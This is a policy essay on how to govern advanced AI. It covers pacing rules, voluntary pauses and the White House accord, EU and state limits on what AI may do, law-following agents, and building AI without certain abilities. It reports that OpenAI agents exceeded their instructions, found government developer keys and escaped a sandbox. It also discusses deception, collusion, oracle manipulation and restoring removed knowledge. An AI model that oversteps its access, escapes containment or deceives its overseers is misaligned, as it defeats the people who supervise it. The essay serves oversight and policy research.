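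The waiting period is an action limit, although its purpose is to slow the growth of capability. It lets a company train a model of any ability and then restricts one use of it. Anthropic could spend the 14 days testing the new model or using it for safety research.

In the extreme case, where AI systems do all the research, each model would still have to wait before it could help build the next, however fast the systems worked. A wait of 14 days allows at most 26 rounds of self-improvement a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days allows about four to six. Training also takes time, so the real numbers would be lower. The rule restricts companies very little while each generation takes many months, but it would restrict them much more if AI systems learned to build their successors within days.

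But the waiting period doesn't limit how large each improvement is. OpenAI's thresholds would do that if someone defined them, so the two plans could work together. The waiting period also ends on a fixed date, whatever the tests have found, unless the agency extends it. It gives evaluators time to find a problem, but the rules on testing and auditing would have to require the company to fix it.

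Companies could also get around the rule, even unintentionally. A model might clean up training data to make its successor safer, and the cleaner data might also make the successor more capable. An older model could keep doing capability research during the wait, so progress would slow only to the extent that the new model was a better researcher than the old one.

### What the companies have done

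OpenAI has paused development twice since the summer. The first pause followed its disclosure of the Hugging Face attack in July. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. In September, Altman told employees that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI paused again by itself.

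*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites that summer. At the Department of Education, the agents found developer keys that gave access to government data, though they collected only public information. In another case, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Hours after the disclosure, OpenAI said it had stopped training its latest models and would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

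In their November post, Altman and Brockman said the September pause covered testing as well as training and followed an agent's escape from a sandbox, a sealed environment for running AI systems. They said it came "at a real competitive cost", Constantin reports. The pause is probably the closest example of pacing so far, because OpenAI made further training conditional on better safeguards. But OpenAI also chose the safeguards and decided when they were good enough.

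Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Landymore reports that the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. This is closer to the aim of pacing than a pause after an accident, because the safeguards would be in place before the model exists.

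Outsiders can find it hard to tell why a company is slowing down. Siddiqui notes that in the same week Altman raised the idea of a joint pause, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was short of computing capacity. A company short of capacity might also slow other work for commercial reasons and describe the decision as caution.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the nearest thing to a common standard. President Trump signed it on September 29 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

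- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from accessing other systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

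The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord is voluntary, although it allows that legislation may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described the accord as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

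A paced limit would need outside auditors of this kind, because somebody has to decide whether a safeguard works. But none of these four layers requires a company to stop at a given level of capability. If an auditor reported that the controls had failed, the company's own board would decide what to do.

### Too little, and in whose hands?

Häggström thinks the companies are offering far too little. He compared the September proposal to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe course is to stop. After reading the November essay, he wrote that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. He assumes that once recursive self-improvement takes off, there will be six more generations of Anthropic's models before people lose control. Six waits of 14 days would delay that by 84 days, and by less if research continued during the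 waits.

Amodei presents the 14 days as a first small step and has said the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The 14-day wait falls far short of his goal of an extra year or two, which he thinks could greatly reduce the risk, but he proposes a longer wait of 60 to 90 days for legislation. By Häggström's arithmetic, six of these longer waits would add up to 12 to 18 months, which overlaps with that goal.

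Häggström knows about the longer proposal, but objects that Amodei won't adopt it without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. He believes a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever its rivals do. This position is called Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness.

The usual answer is that a cautious company that stops alone loses its lead and some of its influence to less cautious ones. Altman and Brockman argue for shared rules for this reason. Amodei adds that a leading company can pull the others toward better practices because they compete with it for employees and customers, though he admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. This is a reasonable argument against stopping alone for years, but a much weaker defense of 14 days, since Anthropic has just delayed its next model by at least three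 times that long without any guarantee from its competitors. Repeating such a delay for every model would set the company back more, but it evidently has some room to go beyond two weeks.

The political scientist Dave Karpf makes a separate objection, that companies should not be setting their own pace at all. On September 29, while executives were at the White House to sign the accord, OpenAI was presenting products meant to make AI more independent. The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu also describes Anthropic's leaked investor prospectus, in which the company laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Managers with that much money at stake have a strong reason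 to conclude that their safeguards are good enough.

Amodei and Altman largely accept the principle. Both say society should help decide how far AI goes, and Amodei wants a law, independent evaluators and an agency that could lengthen the wait. Such a system would answer most of Karpf's objection, because the companies would no longer judge their own safeguards. But it would need a government willing to run it. According to Condon, Trump told reporters in late September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", so for now the companies decide when to slow down and when to start again.

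## The case for limiting what AI may do instead of how able it is

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period limits what AI may do, and some people think all limits on AI should take this form. They would let developers build systems of any ability but use laws to restrict what those systems do, including which decisions they make without a person and what they own or connect to.

### Why judge the act

Tao wants lawmakers to govern AI's decisions and actions, and considers its capabilities ungovernable. A model that can imitate anyone's voice, for example, harms nobody until somebody uses it to deceive. Tao compares this to the way societies govern people. The law leaves people's thoughts alone, even those of prisoners, because thoughts are private and do no harm unless someone acts on them.

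The same ability can also serve good and bad ends. An agent that finds flaws in software can help a bank fix them or help a thief use them to steal, and a limit on actions can forbid the theft while still allowing the repairs.

A limit on what AI may do doesn't require a measure of intelligence. To decide whether a system defrauded a customer, a court needs to know what the system told the customer and whether it was true, not how the system scored on tests. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni made an early version of this argument in *Should AI Technology Be Regulated?*, published in Communications of the ACM. He pointed out that AI is hard to define because there is no clear line between dumb and smart machines. He would leave research alone and have existing agencies regulate applications in fields such as transportation and medicine. People would be responsible for their AI under existing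 laws, and "the AI did it" would be no excuse. If a driverless car crashed, its owner would be responsible at first, and the manufacturer would share responsibility if a defect had contributed.

Tao's comparison with human thought has a weakness, though. Nobody decides how intelligent another adult will be, but a company does decide to build a more capable model, and the law can govern that decision. The law also sometimes acts before any harm is done, as when it restricts who may possess explosives or dangerous pathogens, because waiting until someone misuses them would be too late. A supporter of a ban could say that a superintelligence is more like a pathogen than a thought. The case for action limits is therefore strongest where a single bad act would do limited, repairable harm, and weaker where it could be catastrophic. It also depends on the limits binding a system more capable than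 the people enforcing them.

### Forbidden uses and required oversight

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known limits on what AI may do. Article 5 bans nine uses, according to the European Commission's official guide to the law, *AI Act*, and eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The banned uses include harmful manipulation, social scoring (rating people by their behavior or character) and building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet. The act also bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, but it allows the same ability in other places, such as shops, as a high-risk use subject to conditions.

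The ninth ban took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) explains that it forbids anyone to sell or use a system that generates realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also forbids systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The rule on intimate images shows why some lawmakers prefer to regulate acts, because it depends on whether the person in the picture consented, and no test of a model's ability could show that.

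The act requires human oversight for other risky uses. The Commission's examples of high-risk uses include scoring exams, sorting job applications, deciding who gets a loan and assisting in robotic surgery. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output and to stop the system.

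These oversight duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law entered into force on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the duties will now apply from December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and lending, and from August 2028 to AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the EU has only bought itself time and that the act still requires too much of high-risk systems. Until the duties apply, nobody will know whether Article 14 leads employees to really oversee these systems or just to click "approve".

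### Decisions reserved for people

Some action limits would make sense even if AI made better decisions than people. In *From Ethics to Law*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2023) accepts that autonomous weapons may eventually comply with the law of armed conflict better than soldiers do, but he says the case for a ban is that morality requires a human being to take responsibility for a decision to kill.

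He makes a similar argument about judges and politicians. Their decisions are legitimate partly because of how they reach them, and because others can hold them accountable through elections or the courts. An AI system that gave better rulings would still lack that accountability. This kind of limit doesn't need to change as AI improves, but its downside grows. If a machine would wrongly imprison fewer people than a human judge, keeping the judge means accepting some extra injustice.

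Nuclear weapons are the area where governments have come closest to agreeing on limits to what AI may do. The United States said in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. In November 2024, President Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The next month, Congress passed a defense law that made it US policy not to let AI compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out the president's nuclear orders.

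The joint affirmation is a political statement with no inspections or penalties. It covers only the decision to use the weapons, while the American review also covers the information behind that decision. The difference matters because a president may have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. If the warning came from an AI system's analysis of radar data, a human would still make the decision, but would base it almost entirely on that analysis.

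### Personhood, money and access

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah already deny AI legal personhood. Utah's law lists AI alongside bodies of water, plants and weather. These laws restrict what an AI system can own or sign in its own name, however capable it becomes. Ohio's bill would go further by expressly barring AI systems from owning property or serving as company officers.

Such laws have a gap, because a person can form a company, let an agent run it and approve whatever the agent proposes. The company would own the property and sign the contracts while the agent made the decisions. The laws do still guarantee that somebody other than the AI owns the assets, so a victim has somebody to sue.

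Banking rules have a similar effect. American banks must verify the identity of the person or business opening an account, so an agent usually has to spend somebody else's money through somebody else's account. The *Self-Sovereign Agent* project shows that cryptocurrency offers a way around this.

The rules on network access are weaker. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization, but lawmakers wrote it for people. If an AI agent breaks into a network without being told to, prosecutors may struggle to show that any person intended the break-in. The White House accord covers unintended access more directly, but it is voluntary.

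The companies and people who run agents set most of these limits themselves. A traveler might give an agent a payment card with a $500 limit and access to two booking sites, but no way to run code. The agent could still book the wrong flight or reveal the traveler's plans, but it couldn't spend more than $500. For this reason, Tao recommends limits on resources as a second line of defense behind the controls inside an AI system. These limits fail if the agent can get around them, as OpenAI's agents did with theirs last summer.

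### An AI that prescribes acne treatment

Utah denies AI legal personhood but allows one AI system to prescribe drugs. On October 5, 2026, the state began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The company says this is a first in the United States. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the pilot's conditions.

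The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to their skin. It can't prescribe isotretinoin, for example, an oral drug for severe acne that can cause serious birth defects, even if it is very good at judging who needs the drug.

Human review then loosens in stages:

- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it is issued.
- Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterward.
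- From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

At first the AI only makes recommendations, because no patient gets a drug until a physician agrees. In the next stage, a mistake can reach a patient, but a physician should find it afterward. Once physicians review only a sample of cases, they may never see a particular mistake, though they should eventually find one that is repeated.

Utah's list of drugs makes it reasonable to loosen physician review on fairly limited evidence. If physicians find no serious mistakes in the first 100 cases, a standard statistical rule puts the true rate of serious mistakes at no more than about 3%. After 500 cases without one, the rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. Those rates may be acceptable for a skin cream but would be alarming for chemotherapy, so Utah would need more evidence before loosening review if it added stronger drugs to the list.

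The pilot resembles pacing in that the AI gets more freedom as evidence accumulates, but none of these conditions restricts what the AI knows or how well it reasons. If Nolla Health improved the AI until it could diagnose rare cancers, the AI could still prescribe only the treatments on the list. The regulators need to know how often it chooses the wrong acne treatment, which a physician can judge without a general measure of the AI's intelligence.

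Utah also lets another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. That list is much longer, but the AI may do less, because renewing a prescription continues a treatment that somebody has already chosen. Regulators can restrict which drugs the AI handles or which decisions it makes, depending on where they expect the danger.

This approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose agent. Utah could list the permitted drugs because the job is narrow and physicians already know what can go wrong. A similar list for an agent that manages a company's affairs would be either too short for the agent to be useful or too long to give much protection.

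### Agents that refuse to break the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) suggests a more general rule than a list of permitted actions. The law would require agents in high-stakes roles to refuse to do anything illegal. An agent would be loyal to its user, but only within the law. It would still know how to commit fraud, but its design would make it unwilling to do so.

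The alternative is what they call an "AI henchman", an agent that treats the law purely as a set of risks to its user. It obeys when the consequences of getting caught would be too severe, as a drug smuggler might carefully keep to the speed limit, and breaks the law when doing so would benefit the user overall. They expect some people to want such agents, because an agent that refuses orders is less useful to a user who wants them carried out.

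Earlier scholars often assumed that programmers would have to translate laws into computer code, which is practical only for a few simple rules. Today's models can read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want developers to build agents that can find the relevant law, consider whether an action would break it and consult a lawyer in hard cases. The agents should obey at least the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and tort law, which covers compensation for harm. Obeying every law might be too burdensome, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open which others to include.

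They also leave open what an agent should do when the law is unclear. It could rely on its own reading, but it might then act on a bizarre conclusion. It could instead predict how a court would rule, which keeps humans in charge of interpretation. But some rules that bind the government almost never come before a court, so the agent would have little to base a prediction on.

An agent can break the law only if the law imposes duties on it. O'Keefe and colleagues would make agents "legal actors", with duties but not necessarily any rights. They compare an agent to a knife that could perceive that somebody was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade. They argue that it would be reasonable to require the knife to do so. Their proposal is compatible with the aim of the state personhood laws, since a legislature could impose duties on AI while denying it property and every other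 right. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, points to an analogue in Spanish law, which recognizes certain entities that have no legal personality.

Many crimes require intent or knowledge, and people disagree about whether an AI agent can have either. Courts could infer an agent's intent from its instructions, its training and its written reasoning, much as they infer a person's intent from evidence. Legislatures could also define offenses for AI that depend only on what the agent did and what a reasonable person with the same information would have expected to happen.

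A duty on an agent doesn't provide anybody to punish or to pay compensation, so the law would also impose duties on people. O'Keefe and colleagues identify four groups it could cover, and sketch a possible duty for each:

- Developers would have to take reasonable care to make their agents law-following.
- People who possess an agent would break the law if they knew that it was not law-following, apart from certain exceptions.
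- Whoever makes such an agent available to others would be strictly liable.
- Users would be liable if they knowingly used one.

Lawmakers could choose among these. They might put the heavier burdens on developers, who are few and can better afford to comply before anything goes wrong.

Some legal scholars would rely on liability alone, making developers or users pay when an agent causes harm. O'Keefe and colleagues support liability but think it is too weak by itself. A sophisticated agent may hide what it did. Even when somebody discovers the violation, proving that it caused the harm can be hard, and the company responsible may not be able to pay. Liability works worst against government, because various immunities protect the state and its officials from lawsuits.

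They illustrate this with an example set in a prison. A prisoner needs daily medicine to save his eyesight, and he goes blind after a warden forges a medical note to withhold it as punishment. Under current federal law he can sue the warden, and the state will probably cover the damages. If an AI warden did the same, he couldn't sue it, because the law allows such suits only against a "person". The state would be immune, and the medical staff wouldn't be liable because the AI deceived them. With no one paying damages, no one would have a financial reason to prevent it from happening again.

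Democracies also depend on officials who can refuse illegal orders. A president who tries to seize power illegally needs soldiers and civil servants to cooperate, and some may refuse. Replacing them with AI agents that carry out any order would remove that protection.

O'Keefe and colleagues want to test agents before deployment, especially in government. An agent that scored too low on a test of whether it follows the law could not be deployed. They are less sure about requiring this of private companies, because a full approval system could restrict innovation and personal liberty. Companies might instead have to disclose which laws their agents follow and how reliably. Courts could let people cancel contracts that a lawless agent had induced them to sign, and chipmakers might be able to build chips that run only certified agents.

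One advantage of this proposal is that companies would have less need to choose an AI system's values for everyone. The law is imperfect, but elected legislatures make it and courts settle disputes about what it means. But an agent that only follows the law can still cause harm that no legislature has forbidden, and a government that wanted to abuse its power could change the law first. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that developers can't yet guarantee that an agent will follow any set of rules. A legal duty to build law-following agents therefore depends on progress in alignment.

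The idea has some support in industry and among lawyers. When the article appeared, OpenAI's instructions for its models already included a rule to comply with applicable laws. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a report with 32 authors, followed in May 2026. But the proposal still leaves many details to future research, including how the law should define an AI agent.

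### Regulating uses, models or companies

A legislature that wants to control AI also has to decide whether its rules should apply to particular uses, particular models or the companies that develop those models. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare all three options in their July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment and raise serious objections to regulating uses.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules on uses can burden innovation more than rules on models, because only a few companies develop frontier models but a very large number of people and businesses use them. Their main example is a Texas bill, HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025. It would have covered any AI decision that could materially affect a person's access to a job or to services such as banking and healthcare. Developers, distributors and all business users except small ones would have had to write risk management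 plans and impact assessments. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that it might have covered posting a job advertisement on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees it.

They also think rules on uses would miss some of the worst risks. A model may learn during training to deceive people, before anybody uses it, and an ordinary user has little chance of detecting this. Regulating users makes little sense if the danger is that an AI system might blackmail them. Legislators would also have to predict how people will use a technology whose uses keep changing.

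This is a good objection to relying on users to control a dangerous model, but it is weaker against action limits that bind developers, such as a rule against giving an untested agent access to the internet. Rules on uses also don't all have to be as broad as the Texas bill. Utah's pilot covers one company and a short list of treatments, and the EU's ban on nonconsensual intimate images doesn't require a business to assess every decision it makes.

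Rules on models avoid most of the burden on users. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required safety plans for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that training compute is a poor guide to danger. Some dangers also don't come from any single model, such as a spy stealing an algorithm or a disloyal employee sabotaging a company's safety systems. And a law that covered only models with proven dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for those properties.

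Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer rules that apply to companies, such as those that spend more than $1 billion a year developing advanced general-purpose AI. Regulators could then examine a company's security, training and internal use of AI together. American law regulates many financial companies this way because their products change quickly and can suddenly become risky. Drugs change much more slowly, so regulators approve them one at a time.

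| What the law regulates | Example | Ball and Ramakrishnan's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | Texas's HB 1709: assessments for decisions that affect access to jobs and services | It burdens many users and misses dangers that arise in training |
| Models | California's SB 1047: safety plans for models trained on more than 10^26 operations | Compute is a poor guide to danger, and some risks don't come from a single model |
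| Companies | Rules for developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI | It misses dangerous models from smaller developers |

Ball and Ramakrishnan don't think a company could avoid the spending threshold by splitting into smaller ones, because courts already deal with similar tricks in banking and labor law, and there are so few frontier developers that an attempt would be obvious. They worry more about smaller developers, and admit they have no very good answer if models well behind the frontier could help people build biological weapons. Rules for the largest companies would not be enough in that case, and governments might need strict rules on who can use or even possess a powerful model. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such rules would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation.

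## The case for building AI without certain abilities

The law-following agents that O'Keefe and colleagues want would still know how to commit fraud. Supporters of stricter design limits prefer to leave that ability out. A system can't misuse an ability it doesn't have, and a system that pursues no goals has no reason to deceive anybody or resist a shutdown, so nobody would have to outwit it or catch it misbehaving. The law could require such designs or make the alternatives too expensive to build.

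Building AI without certain abilities works only if developers can leave an ability out without making the system useless, and if the ability stays out once other people use and modify the system.

### Any two of three properties

Aguirre proposes the broadest rule of this kind in Keep the Future Human. His strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would push developers to leave out one of the three. A self-driving car, for example, makes its own decisions in traffic, perhaps better than a person would, but it can only drive. It would therefore remain subject to existing car regulations, without any extra liability.

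Aguirre would allow a personal assistant to be general and autonomous as long as it was fairly weak. It might handle all its owner's email and travel but be unable to design a virus. He would also accept a highly capable and general system if it was passive, meaning largely unable to act by itself. He would forbid a few designs, including AI that replicates and evolves, improves itself autonomously or is deliberately deceptive. His compute caps would be a backstop.

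The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) say in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways to act on the world, which they call "affordances". They argue that removing any one of these would prevent most of the ways in which people could lose control of AI.

Some missing properties are much easier to add back than others. Of the three kinds of system Aguirre would permit, the highly intelligent but passive one is probably the most valuable, and it is also the easiest to convert into the kind he fears. Making it autonomous may take only some software that gives it a goal, a browser and permission to keep going, whereas making a weak assistant highly intelligent takes a new and expensive round of training.

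### Tools, oracles and services

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, was describing passive systems as "tool AI" by 2011. The essayist Gwern quotes him at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. According to Karnofsky, a tool and an agent can start with the same calculation of which action would best serve some objective. The tool then shows the result to a person, while the agent carries it out. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. Karnofsky saw no reason for such software to trick anyone, because it has no goal that depends on which route the driver takes.

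The oracle, a system that only answers questions, is a similar proposal. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that an oracle built to answer as accurately as possible might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or change the world to make it more predictable. Even an oracle that worked perfectly would give enormous power to whoever controlled it. Gwern adds that human review is a weak safeguard for both tools and oracles, because the summary of a plan may leave out the one drawback that people would have cared about, and people check less carefully as they come to trust the system.

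Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, suggested in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that many separate services, each with a limited task, could provide general ability without the need for a single all-purpose system. In drug development, one service might propose molecules, another predict whether they are toxic, and a third plan a trial, while people decided what to pass from one to the next. Together, the services could do much of what a superintelligent agent could do, but none would combine Aguirre's three properties.

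Drexler still takes concerns about agents seriously. The forum post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as writing that "their importance is assumed, not debated". One difficulty with his services is that somebody has to connect them. People would slow everything down, but if software connects them in pursuit of a single goal, the whole collection may behave like an agent even though no part of it would. Bengio and colleagues also warn that narrow systems could collude.

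### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio's own design goes further than tool AI because it is meant to keep goals from forming during training. To build it, he launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

He and his colleagues think today's models pick up goals that nobody specified. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate people, who want to survive and sometimes lie. Reinforcement learning from human ratings then rewards answers for their effect on the person rating them, which encourages flattery. The core of what they call Scientist AI is a Predictor that only estimates how likely a statement is to be true. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe three stages:

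1. Software rewrites the training material to separate what people have claimed from what is true. If a company announces that its product is safe, to take an example from *AI Safety* (2026), the data records that the company made the announcement and leaves open whether the product is safe.
2. Developers train the Predictor on this data to assign probabilities to statements about the world, including statements that no one in the data has made.
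3. Ordinary code, which people can audit, decides whether to release a prediction, withhold it or check it for possible harm first.

The Predictor's target answer to any question is a Bayesian average of what every possible theory of the world predicts. Each theory's weight in the average is proportional to the probability of the observed data if the theory were true, multiplied by a prior that shrinks exponentially with the theory's length. If each extra bit of length halves the prior, a theory that fits the data as well as its rival but takes ten more bits to state gets about a thousandth of its rival's weight. No computer can go through every theory, so a neural network approximates the average.

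Suppose two theories are equally simple and explain the data equally well, but one puts the chance that a new drug will damage the liver at 40% and the other puts it at zero. The Predictor should average them and answer 20%. Ordinary training might settle on either theory and miss the danger half the time, while the average includes any danger that a plausible theory predicts.

The training also has to be what Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariant, meaning it never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses a prediction. A forecast that a candidate will win an election might help the candidate win, but the Predictor would get no reward for that. As a further precaution, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence.

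Such a Predictor could also supervise agents. If an agent proposed to install a software patch, the Predictor would estimate the odds of a particular harm with and without the patch. If the patch would raise the chance of a serious outage from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the odds would increase about tenfold, and a guardrail set to block any action that more than quintupled them would stop the patch.

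Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They consider only disasters that couldn't happen by chance. To cause one, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that very few of the Predictors that training could produce would do this, and that nothing in the training would favor those few.

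The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or people who use an honest Predictor to do harm. Everything else also depends on software that would rewrite the training data, and the 2026 paper gives only requirements for that software, not a finished algorithm.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn the system into an agent. A simple program could repeatedly ask the Predictor what an agent would do to achieve some goal, and carry out each answer. They propose using another copy of the system to block dangerous questions and answers, but they say technical solutions won't be enough without laws and treaties. So even if the Predictor has no goals, its safety partly depends on who controls the software around it.

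### Do tools stay tools?

Gwern objects that people will build agents anyway, because agents are more useful. He says people want to be at their destination without having driven there, rather than to get excellent advice about the route. Having a person approve every step also becomes a greater drawback as AI gets better. Suppose an AI takes nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes one minute to approve it. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, the process takes about 65 seconds, and the person accounts for 60 of them. However fast the AI gets, the process can never be more than ten times as fast as it was at first if the person still has to approve each decision.

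The person may also stop contributing. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. According to Gwern, by around 2007 players were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also argues, less obviously, that being able to act helps a system become more intelligent. Such a system can choose which examples to study, how long to think and which experiments to run, so it learns things that a system with a fixed set of data would miss. It can also do anything a tool can do, because it can choose not to act. His example is AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go that reached professional level by predicting human players' moves and then became superhuman by playing against itself.

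*Tools want to become agents* adds a reason why even a purely advisory system might lead to an agent. If the owner asks the system for the best plan their resources allow, the most powerful of those resources may be the AI itself, so the best plan might be to put the AI in charge.

Bengio and colleagues explain AlphaGo's success differently, attributing it to the unlimited practice games it could generate from the rules of Go, which fit on about a page of code. A system with a good model of the world could likewise generate its own practice data without acting in the world. It could also work out which experiment would be most informative and leave people to run it. But the rules of biology aren't known as those of Go are, and Bengio and colleagues concede that such methods have generally been less successful when the system has to learn the model first. If that doesn't change, Gwern is probably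 right that the best tools will be less intelligent than the best agents.

Another reply is that agents and tools may specialize. Prediction from fixed data could supply most of the intelligence, with a thin layer of software on top to pursue goals. That would weaken Gwern's argument about intelligence, but it would also make a tool very easy to convert into an agent. *llms as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this concern. It considers restricting agents while promoting tools, predicts that people will make agents regardless, and suggests that it may be better for agents to arrive before tools become so good at planning. That is a strange reason to hurry, since nobody knows how to control very capable agents, but the underlying concern is sound, because a better passive system makes the first agent built from it more dangerous.

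So far, the market has behaved as Gwern predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, says that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. The Hugging Face break-in did not lead OpenAI to go back to selling non-agentic tools, so ordinary caution is unlikely to do so.

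Utah's acne pilot shows a similar shift on a small scale, because the AI starts as a tool and becomes an agent once physicians stop approving its prescriptions in advance. The state presumably wants to save physicians' time, and it can't save much if they have to approve every prescription. But the system remains narrow, so it would still pass Aguirre's test. The commercial pressure that Gwern describes works mainly against keeping AI passive and much less against keeping it specialized, because a clinic has little use for a dermatology system with abilities outside medicine.

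The evidence on intelligence is more mixed. By mid-2025, training stages after pretraining were using a growing share of compute, as Gwern would expect, but most compute still went into predicting data. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some components of AI research and development, which is among the most demanding work, but that humans remained involved.

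Companies won't keep their best systems passive voluntarily, but a legal requirement could still help. Laws restrain factories that pollute, even though markets reward them. Aguirre's liability rules would make autonomy more expensive, and Gwern accepts that regulation could slow the adoption of agents, although he thinks there will always be pressure to adopt them. The law would have to cover anyone who turns a passive model into an agent, as well as the company that trained the model.

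### Removing dangerous knowledge

A developer can also leave a model free to act but remove particular knowledge. One method is to filter the training data before pretraining. Another is unlearning, in which the developer trains a finished model further until it does badly on questions about, say, biological weapons, while trying to preserve everything else. Unlearning is cheaper because the developer doesn't have to retrain the model from the beginning. But it often hides knowledge instead of erasing it, and a little more training can bring it back.

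O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the filtering of training data in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and for some of them removed material related to biological threats from the data. They flagged suspicious documents with a list of keywords, then used a classifier to select which of those to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the training compute. The filtered models did much worse on tests of knowledge about biological threats and no worse on unrelated tests.

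The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back, as someone might after downloading an open-weight model. They trained the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with existing safeguards added after training. Those safeguards had typically failed within a few dozen steps.

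This is good evidence that a missing ability can stay missing even when an attacker has full control of the model. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt, so an agent with a search engine might find what its developer had removed unless its access was also restricted. The models were also small, at 6.9 billion weights, and a much more capable one might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology it had been allowed to learn.

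Filtering also works better on facts than on general skills. Instructions for enhancing a pathogen appear in a limited number of documents, which a developer can find and delete, but deception appears in novels, history books and office email. Bengio and colleagues note that deception could also emerge from reinforcement learning. The Sanders–Casar plan to remove abilities such as getting around a shutdown command would face the same difficulty, because the knowledge of computers a model needs to be useful probably includes most of what it would need to get around such a command.

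### Penalizing what a model writes

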